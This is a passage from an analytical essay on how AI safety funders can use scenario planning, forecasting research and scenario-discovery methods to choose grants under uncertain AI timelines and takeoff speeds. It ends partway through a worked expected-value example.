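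This weakens the case for refusing to discuss probabilities, as Newland and Wack did at Shell. If people treat "plausible" as another word for "probable", planners who ask for plausible futures get an unstated judgement of likelihood anyway. The experiment doesn't show that the more extreme values were more accurate, but a set of scenarios is supposed to include futures that planners don't expect.

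Forecasting methods have a similar problem. People are often advised to reduce overconfidence by giving a full forecast distribution, as in the table of arrival dates for AI. Hu and Simmons (2019) tested this advice in ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Hu and Simmons expected a full distribution to reduce overconfidence, but it usually made people more overconfident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. A trustee who has filled in every row of such a table may find it harder to accept that the whole table is wrong.

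On the other hand, giving people numbers doesn't seem to make them reckless, as officials sometimes fear it will. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2015) report survey experiments in which some national security professionals received probabilities as numbers and others in words. Those given numbers were less likely to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information first. A foundation deciding whether to commit its budget or wait for a signpost would benefit from that caution, as long as waiting doesn't do too much harm.

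### Training people to forecast

An American intelligence agency paid for a large test of whether training in scenario methods makes forecasts more accurate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the test, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

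Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scores below add up the squared errors for a question's possible outcomes, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The scores cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

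| Training | Working alone: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week | In teams: first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training did significantly better than those with no training, and those with probability training did significantly better still. The averages in the table suggest that scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had little news to go on. By the middle of a question's life, its benefit had nearly vanished, while probability training was still helping. Imagining more possibilities may be most useful before evidence starts to come in, but these raw averages are only weak evidence for that.

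The researchers running the forecasting tournament dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the tournament and reports that less than an hour of probability training consistently improved accuracy by 6–11%. Funders who rely on forecasts could therefore improve them with little training. But questions in the first two years stayed open for only about three months on average, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for a fifteen-year grant.

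The scenario course also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock, whose team designed the course, had already seen experts make these mistakes without such warnings.

### How stories inflate probabilities

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more likely. In symbols, for any two events *A* and *B*:

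*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*)

People often judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy*. In one experiment they published in 1983, a group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. Parker warns that scenarios can have the same effect, since a hot, urbanised future may feel more likely than a hot future, urbanised or not.

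A takeoff story has the same attraction. "AI research is automated by 2028" includes every way this could happen. "A company solves long-term memory for its agents, and AI research is automated by 2028" includes only some of them, but many readers will find it more convincing because they can see how it would happen. Schoemaker thought this weakness could be useful. If people underrate unfamiliar futures, a vivid story that makes them overrate one might partly cancel that error. But the two errors may not be the same size.

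Tetlock's scenario exercises with political experts show how large the inflation can be. Collins describes one in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book. Experts estimated whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. When they were asked the simple question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the future into many smaller scenarios, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. The experts' probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

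The total was even higher, 2.09, for the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. But even after the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs, who had rightly dismissed the strange possibilities. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that did not happen, most of all among foxes who specialised in the topic.

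The same thing could easily happen to a trustee who gives an early, fast takeoff a 25% chance and everything else 75%. Suppose she writes five different stories of an early, fast takeoff, and each seems to deserve 10%. They add up to 50%, which brings the total to 125%. When she notices the mistake and scales all the numbers down to total 100%, an early, fast takeoff has a 40% chance (50/125). She then switches her grant from the testing organisation, which was the better choice at 25%, to laboratory security, which is better at 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

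Tetlock's result also depends partly on what happened. Canada stayed together, so anyone who gave its break-up a higher probability became less accurate. In 2026 the largest surprises in AI were cases of faster progress than expected, and a forecaster who had been persuaded to give rapid acceleration a higher probability would have seemed right in November. The adding-up error is still an error, because the trustee's 40% came from the number of stories she wrote, and five stories about a plateau would have moved her estimate the other way.

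### Using scenarios without believing them

The experiments suggest that scenarios may improve people's choices while making their probability estimates worse. A person who pictures a bad year can notice that a fishing policy fails in it, and choose a better policy, without knowing how often bad years come. But the vivid picture can also make her overestimate how common bad years are. Mellers and colleagues' training shows that scenarios don't inevitably worsen probability estimates, at least when people also learn to check that their numbers add up.

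None of these studies concerned AI safety budgets. The fishery's computer model could show participants how each strategy would perform in each future. A foundation has no such model, so a vivid story could distort its guesses about both the odds of each future and what a grant would achieve. Lempert's preference for scenarios in such conditions is reasonable, but the experiment that best supports it gave participants far more information about the consequences of their choices than a foundation would have.

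A funder can still guard against the errors the experiments did find. She could write down her estimate of the chance of an early, fast takeoff before reading any scenarios, use the scenarios to look for grants that would fail in them, and then change her estimate only if she can name the evidence for the change.

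## How far the best safety spending depends on timelines and takeoff speed

A funder can take less care in estimating when AGI will arrive if the same grants are best whatever the date. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2022 that the right actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". simeon_c (2022) replied in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, listing some measures that look better if AGI arrives before 2030 and others that look better if it arrives later. He was 85% sure that persuading AI developers to take the dangers seriously is more promising if AGI arrives before 2030, and 90% sure that building a wider community of concerned people is more promising if it arrives later.

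Delaney's *What timelines to act on* and Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) give similar examples. Sarma and colleagues add measures they consider useful on any timeline. Together they sort safety spending roughly as follows.

| Measure | Most useful if AI arrives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work inside AI companies | Soon | The companies that would build it probably already exist |
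| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Soon | There is no time to develop better techniques |
| Outreach to senior researchers | Soon | They can contribute within a few years |
| Technical expertise in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of AI progress | At any time | They help with whatever kind of AI arrives |
| Outreach to school and university students | Late | Most need years before they do their best work |
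| Support for candidates for junior political office | Late | They need time to reach higher office |
| An AI safety community in China | Late | It is slow to build, and China is more likely to lead by then |

So the best measures change with the date, but the table doesn't show by how much, and simeon_c's percentages also cover only the direction of the change. A measure can do more good after 2030 and still be the best choice for an earlier arrival, if the other measures are worse. People disagree about where some measures belong. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, while simeon_c was 70% sure that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030.

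A measure in the middle row, such as the five-year testing organisation, can still be ready too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines many of their preparations may not be ready in time, and they advise starting immediately with whatever people can do fastest.

Timelines can also affect whom to fund. If the founders of an important new organisation seem good but not ideal, simeon_c would wait a couple of years for better ones when there is plenty of time. If AGI may arrive before 2030, he would be more willing to fund the current ones. One reader was worried by this taste for risk because he thought it looks good only to people who are far too sure of their timelines.

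Brundage himself later gave advice that depends on when advanced AI arrives. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (December 2024), he wrote that AI better than people in nearly every domain was almost certain within a few years. He told readers to help within months instead of preparing to have an impact several years later, and he put security first, arguing that nobody can govern AI whose weights are easy to steal. Security might be a good priority on any timeline, but the advice against preparing for later would be poor for a student if such AI didn't arrive until 2045.

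### What a better forecast is worth

Even if the best measures change with the date, a more precise date may not be worth much. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the 2022 spending model to estimate what a funder gains from better timelines. He used a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. A funder who gives the short forecast a probability of *q* follows the spending schedule that is best for that mixture. When she changes the probability to *p*, she can switch to a new schedule, and her gain from switching is:

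*U*ₚ(*S*ₚ) / *U*ₚ(*S*_q) − 1

Here *S*_q and *S*ₚ are the best schedules under her old and new beliefs, and *U*ₚ is the discounted chance of success under her new beliefs.

A funder who goes from near-certainty in the medium forecast to near-certainty in the short one gains 40% by changing her spending schedule, while the opposite correction gains 20%. These figures are not firm, since Cook's worked examples gave gains of 20% and 35%, or 18% and 45% when he modelled a community's capacity for work instead of its money. He also writes that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly sure of short timelines, which is hard to reconcile with his 40% and 20%. The model suggests that a funder loses a lot by being confidently wrong, but it isn't a reliable guide to which mistake is worse.

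Changing the probability by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference, and moving from 40% to 60% made very little, although that would bring the median forward by roughly two years. This makes sense, because a schedule close to the best one does nearly as well. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the error, and a funder who is wrong by 100 points misses a 40% gain. That funder achieves 71% of what was possible (1/1.4), a loss of 29%. A funder who is wrong by 10 points loses about 0.3%.

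A funder also can't expect a 40% gain every time she pays for research on timelines. If she is 95% sure of the medium forecast, then by her own estimate even research that settled the question would have only a 5% chance of changing her mind. Her expected gain is about 2% (5% of 40%), assuming that success is about equally likely on both forecasts. She should therefore pay for forecasts that could overturn a confident belief, but not much for ones that would change 2030 to 2031. By that standard, the new forecasts of November 2026 were worth a lot to someone who had been planning for the late 2030s and little to someone who already expected 2028.

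Cook's model covers only how fast to spend, so it omits the value of a forecast that changes which measures to fund. He was also less confident in these results than in his earlier results about spending.

People can also misuse a forecast. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who drop promising projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which usually turns out to be worse. They treat the median as a deadline, as if work finished later would have no value. Sarma and colleagues think better forecasting is mainly useful for reducing the risk of surprise and showing when to revisit plans. That requires good measurements of current AI capabilities more than a precise date.

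### Where effort does the most good

Even a funder who knew the exact odds of every arrival date would need to know her leverage, or how much good she could do if AI arrived on each date. Differences in leverage can affect her decision more than most revisions to a forecast would. The hypothetical distribution gives a 24% chance that AI matches the best human researchers by the end of 2029. If her effort would do three times as much good in that case as in the others, early arrival should get 49% of the weight in her decision (0.24 × 3 / (0.24 × 3 + 0.76)). If it would do only a third as much good, early arrival should get 10%.

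People who favour focusing on short timelines usually say that safety work achieves more if AI arrives soon. Few others would have time to work on the problem, so each person would contribute more, and the danger is probably greater. Delaney adds that it is easier to predict who will build AI, and how, if it is built soon. Many people in AI safety also work at or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of the influence this gives them if a government took over the work or China moved ahead.

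In their Forethought note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor think this leaves out too much. They compare futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to understand the problem and gather resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate eight more years would multiply its resources by two to six.

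They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. If *P* is the chance that AI does not take over and *V* is the value of the future in that case, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*, counting a takeover as zero. Raising *P* by a small amount Δ*P* is then worth Δ*P* × *V*, and raising *V* by Δ*V* is worth *P* × Δ*V*. Comparing the value of preventing takeover on different timelines therefore requires estimating *V* on each timeline as well as Δ*P*.

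MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V*, which would be 1 for a near-perfect future, by multiplying four probabilities. These were the chances that no group of fewer than 20 people takes control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values hold some power, and that those people then reflect and bargain well.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
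| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The middle date, 2035, scores best because Taylor and MacAskill expect a higher risk of extreme concentration of power in 2027 and more influence for authoritarian governments in 2045. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 only if she could reduce the risk by at least 29% more in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The formula is more useful than the numbers, because many of the inputs are guesses that the two could not fully explain, and they say they might have ranked the short timeline first on a different day. Taylor's result for 2045 also contains an arithmetic error, since the four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.

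They conclude that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, while funders should focus on the long end, nearer 2035. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on improving a future without a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, mainly because *P* is higher then.

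This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. A funder who thinks arrival in 2027 is five times as likely as arrival in 2035 should focus on 2027 unless her money would do more than five times as much good in the later case. That condition holds for the five-year testing organisation, because it would open too late for 2027 but in time for 2035. It probably doesn't hold for laboratory security.

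Leverage also depends on how dangerous the funder thinks AI is, as Delaney's list of considerations shows. Two funders with the same timeline forecasts could therefore want opposite grants. One who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines, and so should focus on those. One who thinks catastrophe is very likely may believe it can't be prevented if timelines are short, and focus on long timelines, where it still might be.

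Delaney thinks the case for favouring short timelines is slightly stronger and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile. In the hypothetical distribution, that is 2030, three years before the median, though any single year would make a poor deadline. Delaney accepts that in theory one should weigh every timeline by its likelihood, and suggests that different people specialise in different timelines. Large funders can cover more of the range than any one person. Although simeon_c had fairly short timelines, he wanted large funders to hedge by paying for work such as AI safety in China.

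### If the date turns out to be wrong

Work aimed at short timelines is also easier to redirect. Delaney notes that people who prepare for short timelines have time to make a new plan if AI turns out to be far off, whereas those who prepare for a late arrival may have no time to change if it comes early. Forethought gives the example of researchers who come together for an urgent project and can later move on to other problems.

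Long-term work can't necessarily wait until AI timelines are clearer. If a field grows by 10–25% a year, starting it three years late leaves it between a quarter and a half smaller at every later date. Spending quickly at the end can't make up for this, because each group of researchers has to train the next.

Long-term research might also be useful even if AI arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that people could hand their unfinished work to AI researchers. The more clearly they had worked out a problem, the better they could direct the AI and the less they would rely on its judgement about what to study. The post applies this especially to theory that has no practical use yet, such as the study of how an ideal agent should make decisions.

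One reader accepted that half a theory is better than none but objected that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, and that the same hours would do more good on current systems. Others doubted that anyone could trust the AI to do the work honestly, or that AI companies would use computing power on a theory their leaders did not respect. Someone replied to the last point that outsiders could do the research with publicly available models, as long as companies kept selling access to their best ones.

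Even with the tenfold reduction, the argument makes some difference to the foundation's choice. Its doctoral places have a 27% chance of producing results in time, and the earlier calculation assumed that late results would be worthless. If late results keep a tenth of their value, the places are worth 34% of their full value on average (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1). To be an equally good choice, they would then have to do about 1.7 times as much good as the testing organisation when both are ready in time, down from 2.2 times. A tenth is a generous estimate for an arrival in 2028, when the students would have barely begun.

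Sarma and colleagues present the case for and against giving short timelines extra weight. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early spending on testing and technical talent will still have been useful. But rules written too early may favour large companies over new ones and get in the way of defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

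The case against is mostly about regulation, so it gives a foundation little reason to avoid funding laboratory security or testing, though money spent there can't be spent on anything else. A foundation that campaigns for strict rules has more reason to worry, because Sarma and colleagues classify such rules as a bet on short timelines, and waiting to see what happens to jobs as a bet on longer ones.

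### Takeoff speed and waiting for a warning

A funder who knew the exact date would still need to know how long takeoff would last to decide whether she could wait for a warning before spending. On Lifland's December 2025 odds, if she waits for the Automated Coder and then pays for security that takes a year to install, she has a 30% chance of being too late, even if only superintelligence is dangerous. The chance is above 60% for the five-year testing organisation, so she would have to start it before the warning even if she expected takeoff to last several years.

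Takeoff speed also affects which research is worth funding, according to the 2022 post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research. In a slow one, many of the problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies will work on them anyway. A funder would then do more good by paying for work the companies are likely to neglect. For example, according to the post, companies will probably try simple ways of using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, even without encouragement. A grant for a simple version might therefore be wasted in a slow takeoff, but one to test where the method fails could still be valuable.

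Institutions can learn from an incident only if they can respond before a worse one happens. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. If it needed two years to pass a law after an incident, it would have three chances to correct its mistakes in a six-year takeoff and none in a one-year takeoff.

Amodei also explains why waiting can be sensible. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so early rules might have burdened companies and still missed the main risks. It therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei says the risks became undeniable in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage leading models could do to computer security. He now wants the government to require testing and have the power to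 block releases, but worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting may have led to better proposals, but it left the United States without binding rules of this kind when the danger appeared.

Governments and funders can wait for evidence before deciding how to respond, but they have to build the means of responding beforehand. For example, they can time help for displaced workers to conditions in the labour market, but Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislation and administration to set up.

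People started expanding the supply of safety auditors too late. Brundage writes in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026) that there are too few qualified auditors to inspect hundreds of AI companies thoroughly, so they will have to concentrate on a few dozen at most, and on a narrow set of risks. He thinks there might have been enough by late 2026 if governments had created demand for audits earlier and the field had spent 2025 expanding. A foundation could pay to train auditors now and decide later which companies and risks they should examine first.

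Forethought expects takeoff to be slow if AI arrives late, for two reasons. AI can improve software faster than it can expand chip production, and will probably automate software improvement first. If each improvement in AI is difficult, that also delays AI's arrival and slows takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. Chips accumulating over time could be part of the reason, since *AI 2040* found that this could make takeoff faster after a failed slowdown. The *Short timelines* post also argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

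Takeoff speed affects how much money a funder should keep in reserve. In a slow takeoff, she might be able to run as many AI researchers as she can afford, all equally skilled and with no need for recruitment. Forethought thinks this could make large sums much easier to spend well. If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, she may not have time to spend any of the money.

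## How to build scenarios that change which measures are worth funding

A funder can leave most uncertainties about AI out of her scenarios and include only those that would change how she ranks the measures she could fund. The date when AI matches the best human researchers belongs in the scenarios, because an early date favours laboratory security and a late one favours doctoral places. She can probably leave out which company gets there first if she would fund the same security at any of them.

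Even a dramatic event may not change which measures are worth funding. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) describes how analysts helped Israel's government compare four strategies for supplying natural gas. When they tested a sudden cut-off of gas from Egypt, the order of the strategies stayed the same. Most of the differences between the strategies came from the cost of imported liquefied gas relative to gas from Israel's own deep-water fields. If imports were expensive, the government would do best to rely on its own fields, and if they were cheap, it would do better to use both. Nobody knew the ratio, so the analysts suggested developing the fields and preparing for import terminals without finishing them.

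Some variables are partly under the funder's control. Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given. For example, a foundation that only trains researchers can treat the security of AI companies as part of the background, but one that pays for security should count it among its measures. Other variables change how much is at stake without changing how the measures rank, and the funder can include those in her benefit scores without writing another scenario.

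### Two-axis grids

Most scenario planners build their scenarios from two variables. As Lempert describes the method, they list the outside factors that could affect a decision and the forces behind those factors, then pick the two forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. They combine the extremes of each force to get four scenarios, write a story for each one, and check that it is consistent.

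Four stories are easy to remember, and a grid can show effects that planners would miss if they looked at each variable alone. Convergence Analysis combines three scenarios from the economist Anton Korinek (AGI in about 5 years, AGI in about 20 years, or business as usual) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but prefer the earlier date if safety turned out to be easy.

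But the axes can be too vague. Lempert cites a government-sponsored exercise in which participants split into three groups with contradictory ideas of what the axes meant, and each group published its own report. Takeoff speed could easily cause the same confusion, since Bostrom and Christiano define a slow takeoff very differently. Trustees should agree on a definition in months before anyone scores a grant.

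Planners also have to choose the axes before they know which variables affect the decision. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) warns that cutting a long list of uncertainties down to a few drivers at the start loses plausible combinations, including surprising ones. Parker, in the talk reported by Maven's Notebook, said that people brainstorming together produce fewer ideas than they would alone, because nobody can think of new ideas while discussing someone else's. So the trustees should each write down the variables they think matter before they meet.

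### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis* allows more than two variables. Planners give each variable a few possible values, list all the combinations, and discard those that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios this way. Its researchers began with 25 variables that could change important decisions. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible and made each a yes-or-no question, giving 512 combinations (2⁹).

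Each question has a definition that people can check. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and America's lead over China is "narrow" if it is under a year. A multilateral safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China.

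The researchers then removed combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, a rule that alone removes 128 combinations, or a quarter of the total. This rule is itself a forecast, and it could be wrong, because two governments could start a race just by expecting AI research to be automated soon. The researchers also left out futures with powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. They did not think such futures were unlikely. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future, which they later developed into five main scenarios with several endings.

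The Centre chose not to give likelihoods for its scenarios, but readers may supply their own. Lempert reports that many users of a well-known set of climate emissions scenarios published without probabilities counted the scenarios or treated them as equally likely. If readers did this with the Centre's set, their estimates would depend on which scenarios its researchers had chosen to keep.

A set made for policymakers may also leave out what a safety funder needs. The Centre considered a variable for a sudden takeoff, in which a developer goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its nine variables, reasoning that a sudden takeoff mostly makes misalignment more likely. But a foundation choosing between a measure that takes one year to work and one that takes five needs to know how long takeoff will last, even if the chance of misalignment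 stays the same.

### Too many combinations

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, calls the variables that determine which interventions are appropriate *strategic parameters*. There are many of them, and just ten variables with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations (5¹⁰). Considering each combination for one minute would take almost 19 years without a break. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason through all the combinations of at most four to six variables, depending on how many values each has.

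Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, used 14 variables that could combine in 15,116,544 ways. They surveyed experts about each variable and used software to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. Four is a manageable number, but these scenarios describe what experts already expect, which is a weakness in a set meant to prepare people for surprises. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 factors influence each other and the risk of catastrophe. A planner can represent a grant as a change to one factor and follow its effects, but this works only if the diagram is right, and there has been no earlier transition to advanced AI to check it against.

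Which combinations the ranking test removes depends on the decision. If only three of the ten variables can change which grant is best, 125 combinations remain. The test can also reduce the number of values for each variable. A foundation might consider five arrival dates and find that security is best for the first two and doctoral places for the other three, so it needs only two values, "early" and "late". If the other two variables also had two values each, it would have at most eight scenarios. It should still test some variables in pairs before dropping them, because two variables that do not change the best grant separately may change it together.

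### Scenario discovery

In Robust Decision Making, planners run a plan through a computer model under many different assumptions. *Scenario discovery* is the step in which software looks for a short description of the runs where the plan failed. The description, or *box*, gives a range for each of a few variables, such as "rainfall falls by at least 10%". Two fractions measure how good it is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

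density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

High coverage means the box leaves out few failures, and high density means it includes few successes. *Interpretability*, or how easy the box is to understand, is harder to measure, so analysts usually just count the conditions.

Lempert gives the example of American research on low-carbon energy, which examined the conditions under which limiting greenhouse gases to a given level would be very expensive. The analysts combined three levels of progress in nuclear power with two levels in each of seven other technologies, which gave 384 runs. Lempert reports the density and coverage of three possible descriptions, and the approximate number of runs can be calculated from these figures.

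| Technologies that make little progress | Runs inside the box | Costly runs inside it | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 62 | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 45 | 94% | 58% |

Each extra condition makes the warning more reliable but leaves out more of the costly futures. Lempert presents the box with two conditions, which gives policymakers the simple message that if carbon capture and transport both disappoint, the target may be unacceptably expensive whatever happens to wind, solar and nuclear power.

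Analysts usually find these boxes with the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM), which starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts off a small part. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 runs, of which 30 are of interest. One variable has three categories, and the other is a number between 0 and 2. PRIM can remove any one of the three categories, or a thin slice from the top or bottom of the number's range, so it has five possible first cuts.

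The simplest rule is to choose the cut that leaves the highest share of interesting runs. In the example, this removes a lot of data, including five of the 30 interesting runs. A more patient rule chooses the cut with the largest value of:

(*y*_new − *y*_old) / (*n*_old − *n*_new)

Here *y* is the share of interesting runs in the box and *n* is the number of runs in it. Dividing by the number of runs removed makes the software choose a smaller cut instead. The software then repeats the process from the new box.

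The final box can be accurate but hard to use. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, PRIM searches 882 runs of an American renewable energy policy for 89 cases of interest. The first box it finds contains only cases of interest (100% density), but it captures just 51% of them (coverage) and restricts six variables, which a trustee would struggle to remember. Analysts can go back to an earlier, larger box in the sequence. Uncertain Futures, a website on such methods, explains that they can also widen a box by undoing an unnecessary cut, then remove the runs it contains and search the rest for another kind of failure.

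In scenario discovery, analysts typically use PRIM to separate two classes, such as success and failure, but a funder wants to know which of several measures is best. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapt it with a measure called *Gini impurity*:

*I* = 1 − Σ *f*ᵢ²

*f*ᵢ is the share of runs in a box where measure *i* is best. If the same measure is best in every run, *I* is zero. If three measures are each best in a third of the runs, *I* is two thirds. Cutting the box to reduce *I* picks out futures in which the funder's choice is clear.

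People find some of these computed scenarios easier to use than others. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on boxes that combine several variables into one, which can make a description shorter and more accurate. Users preferred these boxes, but mainly when the combined variables were similar in meaning. They would probably accept a box that combines growth in chips with growth in software efficiency, but not one that combines chip growth with public opinion. In interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional, qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what to consider. They found computed scenarios more useful for understanding trade-offs and making a choice.

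### Small, diverse sets

A board can discuss only a few of the thousands of scenarios a computer can produce. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for selecting a small set that exposes the weaknesses of plans and also covers very different futures. The paper applies the method to infrastructure in three African river basins.

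Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a version with two steps. They first keep only the scenarios in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range. They then calculate the distance *d* between each pair of the remaining scenarios, based on how different the outcomes are, and choose the small set with the highest diversity *D*:

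*D* = (1 − *w*) · min(*d*) + *w* · mean(*d*)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. The average distance rewards a set that is spread out, but it can be high even if two scenarios are almost the same. The minimum distance penalises near-duplicates. Eker and Kwakkel tested the approach on an invented problem in which a city decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. Policies designed for the selected scenarios were more robust than those designed for a single standard scenario.

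They also warn against choosing scenarios based on the weaknesses of one plan. A foundation that looks only for futures in which its testing organisation fails may miss those in which doctoral places or security fail.

Measuring the diversity of a set of scenarios is easier than building a diverse set. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found that the stories behind the United Nations climate panel's emissions scenarios were less diverse than they could have been. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) found six global sets fairly diverse, but noted that adding scenarios to cover more futures can also add redundant ones. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, offer software that picks a diverse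 set from a morphological analysis. *Scenario search* reports that, in a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, a set chosen by optimisation was more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than one from a grid.

A diverse set of scenarios can still be useless to a funder if they differ only in ways that don't affect her grants. She can avoid this by choosing scenarios that differ in how much good each grant would do.

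### Other variables to consider

Besides timelines and takeoff speed, the ranking could depend on the difficulty of alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, AI companies will probably manage it without many more researchers, and the main remaining danger is that people steal or misuse the models, which favours funding security. If it is hard but possible, extra researchers could matter most. If it is close to impossible, somebody has to show this convincingly enough to stop companies from going ahead, which makes a testing organisation more valuable. The difficulty of alignment therefore passes the test, but it is a poor basis for a plan that depends on waiting for news, because people may disagree about it until the dangerous systems exist.

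The number of leading developers mostly affects security. If one company is far ahead, protecting its models protects the most dangerous systems. If six companies are within months of each other, a thief can go to the least secure, and a grant that protects one company achieves much less. The Centre for Future Generations adds that a large lead could give the leader more time for alignment and make it easier for governments to step in. The variables are therefore related, so planners should not multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

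Governments' willingness to act matters most for the testing organisation, because its results could stop a dangerous release if a government acts on them but do little good if companies can ignore them. Security at a company depends less on the law, because the company has its own reasons to protect its models from theft.

### A worked example

Suppose the foundation's trustees start again with new estimates, also invented. They call AI's arrival early if AI matches the best human researchers by the end of 2032, and call takeoff fast if AI then far surpasses them in less than a year. They score how much good one large grant would do in each future.

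| | Early, fast takeoff | Early, slow takeoff | Late, fast takeoff | Late, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Laboratory security | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Testing organisation | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Doctoral places | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

If the trustees plan only for the likeliest future, a late and slow takeoff, they will fund doctoral places. If they weight all four futures by their chances, the expected values are:

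- Laboratory security: 0.20 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 = 4.5
- Testing organisation: 0.20 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.40 × 6 = 5.5
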